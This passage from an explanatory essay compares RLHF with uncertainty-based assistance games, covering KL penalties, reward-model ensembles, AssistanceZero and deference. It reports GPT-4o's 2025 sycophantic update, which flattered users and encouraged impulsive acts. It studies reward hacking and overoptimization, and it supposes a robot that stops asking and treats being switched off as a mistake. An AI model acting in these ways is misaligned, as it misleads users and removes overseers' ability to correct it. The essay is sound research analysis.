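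It would be tempting to use this against Russell: if RLHF is Bayesian inference, it already carries uncertainty. But the uncertainty is about which text to produce. A policy that gives two responses equally often has not thereby expressed any doubt about which one people prefer. Uncertainty about preferences would need a prior over possible reward functions, and each comparison would update it:

P(θ | comparisons) ∝ P(θ) · P(comparisons | θ)

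Here θ stands for the parameters of the reward function, as in an assistance game. More comparisons would normally narrow the distribution over θ. Korbak and colleagues' formula instead uses a single known reward function, r. The developer chooses λ separately, so if ten comparisons and ten thousand comparisons led to the same r, they would also lead to the same π*.

The initial policy carries some indirect information about preferences, since it learned from text that people chose to write. The reward model was also probably trained on few responses like the ones the initial policy would almost never give, so penalizing them is a sensible precaution. But the penalty applies equally to good and bad responses that are equally unusual. If the padded response in the example were brilliant and deserved its score of 3, the penalty would suppress it just as strongly.

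Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model is only a proxy, but they take it as given. If the reward model is wrong, better inference moves the policy closer to the wrong target. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, similarly finds that multiplying by an exponential of the reward improves welfare when the objective is stable and aligned, but can amplify the error when it is not.

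### What retraining could add

Iterated RLHF changes r itself. Gao and colleagues estimated its benefit from their RL formula, R(d) = d(α − β log d). Suppose developers split a total distance d into k equal rounds and retrain the reward model before each one. A single round then adds

(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k))

and k rounds add up to

d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold reward. With the earlier invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.4, a policy that travels a distance of 8 against one fixed reward model ends past the peak, with a gold reward of 1.35. Two rounds would raise this to 3.56 and four rounds to 5.78.

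The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Adding the distances has some support, because d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps in Gao and colleagues' runs. Constant α and β are harder to believe, because they imply that the tenth round would improve the policy as much as the first, even though the easiest improvements would be gone by then. The formula also fails at very short distances, so developers cannot gain without limit by retraining ever more often. The estimate does capture why fresh comparisons should help. They cover the kinds of responses the policy has begun to give, where the old reward model was least reliable, but they do nothing about the ordinary noise that Gao and colleagues associate with α.

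Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, working at Russell's center, reached a more qualified result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources make it impossible to improve them all at once. In one example, a recommendation system optimizes advertising revenue and engagement quality but leaves out content diversity and community well-being. Users benefit at first, but eventually the system takes so much from the omitted attributes that everyone is worse off than at the start. They prove that, under certain conditions, any fixed incomplete objective leads to unlimited losses if the robot optimizes it for long enough.

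They then let the person inspect the world at regular intervals and replace the objective or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing, because the robot could sacrifice a huge amount of an attribute its objective omits for a tiny gain before the first inspection. The best worst-case strategy is therefore to switch the robot off immediately.

Updating the objective reliably helps once the robot no longer wastes resources and the person always specifies the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. The robot must also move slowly enough that the person can revise the objective before those priorities change. Even then, progress can stop short of the best outcome. To guarantee that outcome, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also require the robot to leave the omitted attributes unchanged between updates.

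This supports Russell's view that a fixed objective is dangerous and that people should keep correcting it. But it relies on a person who sees the whole state of the world and knows exactly what matters in it. Raters who compare two chatbot responses see much less, and the comparison may not reveal which attribute the reward model has neglected.

### When fresh feedback made the target worse

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

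According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can favor agreeable responses, so they probably amplified the problem. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

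The ratings were fresh and came from the people the system was meant to serve. But as with the robotic hand, they could still mislead, because someone may enjoy a flattering answer now and regret acting on it later. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the neglected attribute was users' longer-term interests, and the new signal instead gave more weight to their immediate satisfaction.

OpenAI's checks before the release had a similar weakness. Its standard tests looked good, and a small group of users liked the new model. But OpenAI judges such user trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to training. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI, which had no test specifically for sycophancy at that stage, released the update anyway.

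This case shows that collecting more recent feedback does not guarantee a better target. It does not show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, because the explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment of several changes made at once. Nor can one case show that retraining usually makes reward models worse. The recovery also depended on human feedback, though of a broader kind. OpenAI monitored how the model behaved in use, decided it did not want that behavior, and restored the previous version.

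### Which claims the two practices answer

A KL penalty mainly addresses the claim that the target stays fixed during optimization. It leaves the target fixed but keeps the policy closer to the responses on which the reward model was trained, so the reward model's errors can do less damage. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback addresses the claim more directly, because it replaces the target between rounds. The target still stays fixed within each round, and for as long as a released model goes without an update.

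The target is still a proxy under a KL penalty or with fresh human feedback. Retraining can make it a better proxy if the new judgments reflect what people want, and the GPT-4o case shows why that condition matters. Neither practice gives the reward model a measure of its own uncertainty. The penalty discourages unusual responses by the same rule whether the reward model has good evidence about them or none.

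KL penalties and fresh human feedback mostly don't address the claim about the deployed model. Fresh comparisons could teach a chatbot to ask tenants more questions or to agree with whatever they already believe, depending on what raters reward.

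## Would keeping uncertainty about human preferences work better?

Russell proposes that machines stay uncertain about what people want instead of treating a fixed objective as certainly correct. How much this would help depends on which of RLHF's failures come from false confidence in the reward model, and on how the machine uses its uncertainty.

### Which problems would uncertainty fix?

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe 23 problems with RLHF in their survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They call 13 tractable, meaning that better methodology could deal with them within RLHF, and 10 fundamental, meaning that overcoming them would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They acknowledge that the distinction is soft.

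The table sorts the problems closest to Russell's objection by remedy. The last column is an assessment that Casper and colleagues do not make.

| Problem | Their label | Main remedy | Would uncertainty about the reward help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy moves to responses that a stale reward model scores badly | Tractable | Fresh labels | Yes, by signaling when to collect them |
| The reward model learns the wrong lesson from correct labels | Fundamental | More varied comparisons | Yes, if uncertainty is high where the model is wrong |
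| Optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to reward hacking | Fundamental | Less optimization or a more cautious reward | Yes, on the same condition |
| Raters can be misled | Fundamental | A realistic model of how raters judge | Not by itself |
| One reward function stands for people who disagree | Fundamental | Several reward functions and a fair way to combine them | Not by itself |
| The policy learns the wrong goal even from correct rewards | Fundamental | More varied training situations | No |

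So the complaint that the target is frozen mostly concerns a problem that Casper and colleagues consider tractable. The usual solution is iterated RLHF, which retrains the reward model on fresh labels, though retraining too often wastes labels. Fresh labels also miss some errors, because responses that the reward model underrates gradually disappear from the policy's output and raters never get the chance to correct the mistake.

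Uncertainty does not protect a machine from misleading evidence. Suppose a machine has to work out whether confident letters or clarifying questions serve tenants better. It starts out thinking both equally likely, and it assumes that raters pick the better response 70% of the time. In fact, raters find confident letters persuasive and pick them 60% of the time whether or not they are better. After 100 comparisons, 60 for letters and 40 for questions, Bayes' rule has multiplied the odds in favor of letters by

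(0.7/0.3)^(60 − 40) ≈ 23 million

The machine started out uncertain and updated correctly given its assumptions, but it now assigns a probability near 1 to something the evidence does not support. If its assumptions had included that raters favor letters regardless of quality, the comparisons would not have changed its estimates. It could then have looked for better evidence, such as whether the tenants got their deposits back.

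Disagreement between people causes a similar difficulty. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% in major RLHF projects. Standard reward models treat the disagreement as noise, so they learn the majority's preference. If 60% of people slightly prefer one kind of answer and 40% strongly prefer another, more comparisons only increase the reward model's confidence in the majority's choice. Fitting several reward functions only partly solves the problem, because simple comparisons are not enough to recover a mixture of them without further context. Even a machine with complete information about everyone's preferences would need a rule for weighing them. Casper and colleagues therefore describe this as a limitation of AI alignment in general, not of RLHF in particular.

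The survey recommends taking reward uncertainty into account, but gives it only one paragraph. That paragraph mentions reward-model ensembles, risk aversion, safe "shield" policies, and policies that avoid situations absent from the reward model's training data. Elsewhere, the survey presents assistance games as a framework for understanding RLHF in which asking the human is one of the machine's possible actions.

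### Why uncertainty alone changes nothing

Suppose developers replace the single reward r with a probability distribution over possible reward functions r_θ, and train the policy to maximize the expected reward minus the usual KL penalty. It makes no difference whether they average over responses or reward functions first, so

E_θ[E_y[r_θ(x, y)]] − λ · KL = E_y[r̄(x, y)] − λ · KL, where r̄(x, y) = E_θ[r_θ(x, y)]

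Only the average reward r̄ affects which policy is best, so the best policy is the same whether the plausible reward functions agree perfectly or differ widely. This is the mathematical basis for Russell's concession about machines that can never receive further evidence.

In the earlier example, the reward model gave a good answer 1, a mediocre one 0.5 and a rare one padded with legal citations 3. Suppose the five reward models in an ensemble all give the first two answers those same scores, but three give the padded answer 5 and two give it 0. The padded answer's average is still 3, so a policy trained on the average at λ = 0.5 would still give that answer 62% of the time, even though the models' disagreement is an obvious reason to distrust its score.

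For uncertainty to matter, the machine must be able to learn more before it acts, or its objective must penalize uncertainty.

### Turning uncertainty into caution

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives a cautious reward by imagining an adversary who can replace the machine's beliefs about the reward with more pessimistic ones, but pays a price proportional to the KL divergence between the two. If the adversary's price per nat equals the KL penalty coefficient λ, the worst case is

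cautious reward = −λ log E[exp(−r/λ)] ≈ mean − variance/(2λ)

The approximation is exact when the possible rewards follow a normal distribution. The cautious reward approaches the mean as λ grows and the lowest score from any ensemble member as λ shrinks. λ could take a different value in each of its two uses, but the paper uses the same value for simplicity.

In the three-answer example, the exact formula lowers the padded answer's reward from 3 to 0.91 at λ = 1 and to 0.46 at λ = 0.5. The results are:

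| λ | Padded answers, average reward | True value | Padded answers, cautious reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.726 | 2% | 0.778 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.559 | 1% | 0.815 |

With a single reward model, no KL penalty could raise the true value above 0.748. The cautious reward does better because it penalizes the answer the members disagree about while still letting the policy favor the good one. But if all five members had given the padded answer a 3, the variance would have been zero and the cautious reward would have made no difference.

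Developers have to choose caution deliberately, because another way of adding uncertainty to RLHF can have the opposite effect. *A Unifying Lens* extends Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation of the KL penalty to an uncertain reward and gets the same formula with the signs reversed, so uncertainty raises the effective reward. The padded answer would then score 4.5 at λ = 1.

Caution also requires uncertainty estimates that track the reward model's real errors. Standard training data makes these estimates harder to get, because it records a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same choice. With five ensemble members, the typical error in the estimated variance is also large, at about 71% of the true variance.

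### What happened when researchers tried ensembles

Ensembles are the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested ensembles in a setup modeled on Gao and colleagues'. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, and each proxy in the main experiments had 44 million. They trained five proxies on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

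In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, neither cautious rule led to overoptimization, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. All three rules still ended with higher gold rewards than single reward models, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Since averaging also beat single models, some of the benefit came from averaging out individual errors rather than from caution.

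Overoptimization was harder to control in RL, where the cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (λ = 0.01). With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed λ = 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. During training with noisy labels, the variance among the ensemble members' scores grew by about 2.5 times when the policy maximized the average score, but by only about 20% when the objective included a penalty for variance. This is good evidence that policies drift toward responses on which reward models disagree, and that a penalty for variance can prevent this.

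But the labels in this experiment came from the gold model, with at most some random noise added. Human raters also make systematic mistakes, and every member of an ensemble can learn those. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members did not. Comparisons determine only the gaps between scores, so they also had to add a term to the training loss to keep the members' scores on a common scale.

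The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data, but two with different pretraining would choose different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time. Combining reward models into an ensemble improved the selections. When the largest reward models selected among summaries, an even larger reward model rated the selected summary above the initial policy's 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% for an ensemble whose members did not.

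Even the more diverse ensembles failed in ways their members shared. After RLHF for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data. Policies trained on three of the five individual members did much the same. In one summarization task, the summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the source. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues demonstrated these failures with an ensemble that averaged its members' scores, but a more cautious way of combining them can help only to the extent that the members disagree. They suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but underestimate it far away, where overoptimization pushes policies and all the members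 may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

These results challenge an assumption behind many cautious methods. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simulated environments by discounting uncertain rewards. Singha assumed that the expected error in the reward is never larger than some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. An ensemble violates this assumption when all its members agree on the same wrong judgment about long summaries.

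In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) describe each response by a set of non-negative features. Their reward model treats both the features and their weights as random, with priors that push most of them toward zero. In a best-of-n test, a standard reward model led to overoptimization as KL divergence grew, while the Bayesian one continued to track the gold reward. On comparisons where the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. This is encouraging because length is one of the biases that the members of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles shared.

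It is unclear how much of this improvement came from uncertainty, since a preference for fewer features could also stop a reward model from relying on length. Two human experts also compared 50 pairs of responses from the original model and the policy trained with the Bayesian reward model. They preferred the trained policy 51% of the time and called 18% of the comparisons ties. This test did not include a policy trained with a standard reward model.

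### An assistant that learns while it works

A cautious system still has to ask people questions to reduce its uncertainty, and choosing good questions also depends on knowing where the uncertainty lies. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found in 2022 that choosing comparisons by how much an ensemble of reward models disagreed about them worked no better than choosing them at random. The disagreement was only weakly related to the models' errors, partly because all the models came from the same language model.

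Laidlaw and colleagues ran a more ambitious test in Minecraft. A human and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and only the human can see the plan. The grid allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

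AssistanceZero, the algorithm that trains the assistant, is based on the chess and Go program AlphaZero. Its neural network predicts the plan and the human's next action from everything that has happened so far, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare moves. The assistant estimates the reward for each move by averaging over the plans it considers possible. As the argument about averages implies, averaging alone would not distinguish the assistant from a machine with a fixed objective, but this average changes after every human action. For example, when the assistant built walls too high and the human removed one block, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

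In tests on new houses, a simulated human working alone took 200 actions, each placing or removing a block, and completed 71% of the house. With the assistant, the human took 158 actions and the pair completed 80%. An assistant trained on the same game with a standard RL algorithm barely helped, and even with its best version the human took 191 actions. The assistant therefore needs both the right game and an algorithm that can cope with so much uncertainty.

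Sixteen people then built houses alone, with AssistanceZero, with a human expert, and with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for the human expert.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with a pretrained model and with the imitator, which corresponds to the supervised stage that usually precedes RLHF, but not with RLHF itself. They explain that raters would struggle to judge single moves, such as a step to the left, and that standard RLHF does not account for a second player. Their results show that large assistance games can be solved and that learning during a task can be useful, but not that assistance games work better than RLHF.

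The assistant also needs a model of human behavior to learn from what people do. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight such models. The two that assumed people act almost optimally predicted real players' actions very badly. Assistants trained with those two performed worst, even though all the assistants faced the same uncertainty about the plan. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of real players.

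Chatbots would need much more complicated models of people and a way to score success. In Minecraft, the program has the plan and can count correct blocks. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using one language model to play the user and another to judge whether the assistant completed the user's task. The judge would be given the task description, so fooling the simulated user would not be enough to earn a high score. But the judge would still be a proxy, and a capable policy might learn to exploit its errors.

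### When should an assistant stop deferring?

Critics of assistance games object that the machine's deference may not last. Suppose the robot in the hotel example watches Harriet for a while and concludes that the room is worth between +2 and +18 to her, instead of between −40 and +60. The average is still +10, but the robot now expects her to approve the booking wherever the value falls in that range, so asking adds nothing. If interrupting her lowers the payoff by even 0.1, the robot does better by booking without asking. If she tries to switch it off, it will conclude that she is making a mistake. AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

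Defenders can reply that if the robot is right, Harriet loses nothing, because she really would have approved. The danger is that the robot can become certain of something false. As the example of the persuasive letters shows, this can happen even when it updates correctly, if its model of human behavior is bad. Bayes' rule also cannot restore a possibility that the robot ruled out at the start. If the robot never considered that Harriet might care about noise, it will misread her refusal of a cheap room above a nightclub.

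A better reply is to design the robot to always keep some doubt about its whole model of Harriet. Even a little doubt is enough to make it defer to her when a mistake would be serious. Suppose it thinks there is a 99% chance that an action is worth +10 to her and a 1% chance that its model is wrong and the action is worth −500. Acting immediately is worth 4.9 on average. Asking is worth 9.9 if she would stop the action in the bad case, so the robot should ask unless the interruption itself would reduce the value by more than 5. If a mistake were worth only −5, asking would add just 0.05, and the robot could reasonably act without asking.

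But ordinary updating will shrink that doubt each time Harriet approves. To preserve it, designers could have the robot assume that her preferences may change, or that any new situation may involve something its model leaves out. This fits Russell's expectation of lasting uncertainty, but designers have to choose to add these assumptions because an assistance game does not guarantee them. The Minecraft experiment did not test this approach, since the plan never changed during a game and a misplaced block did little harm.
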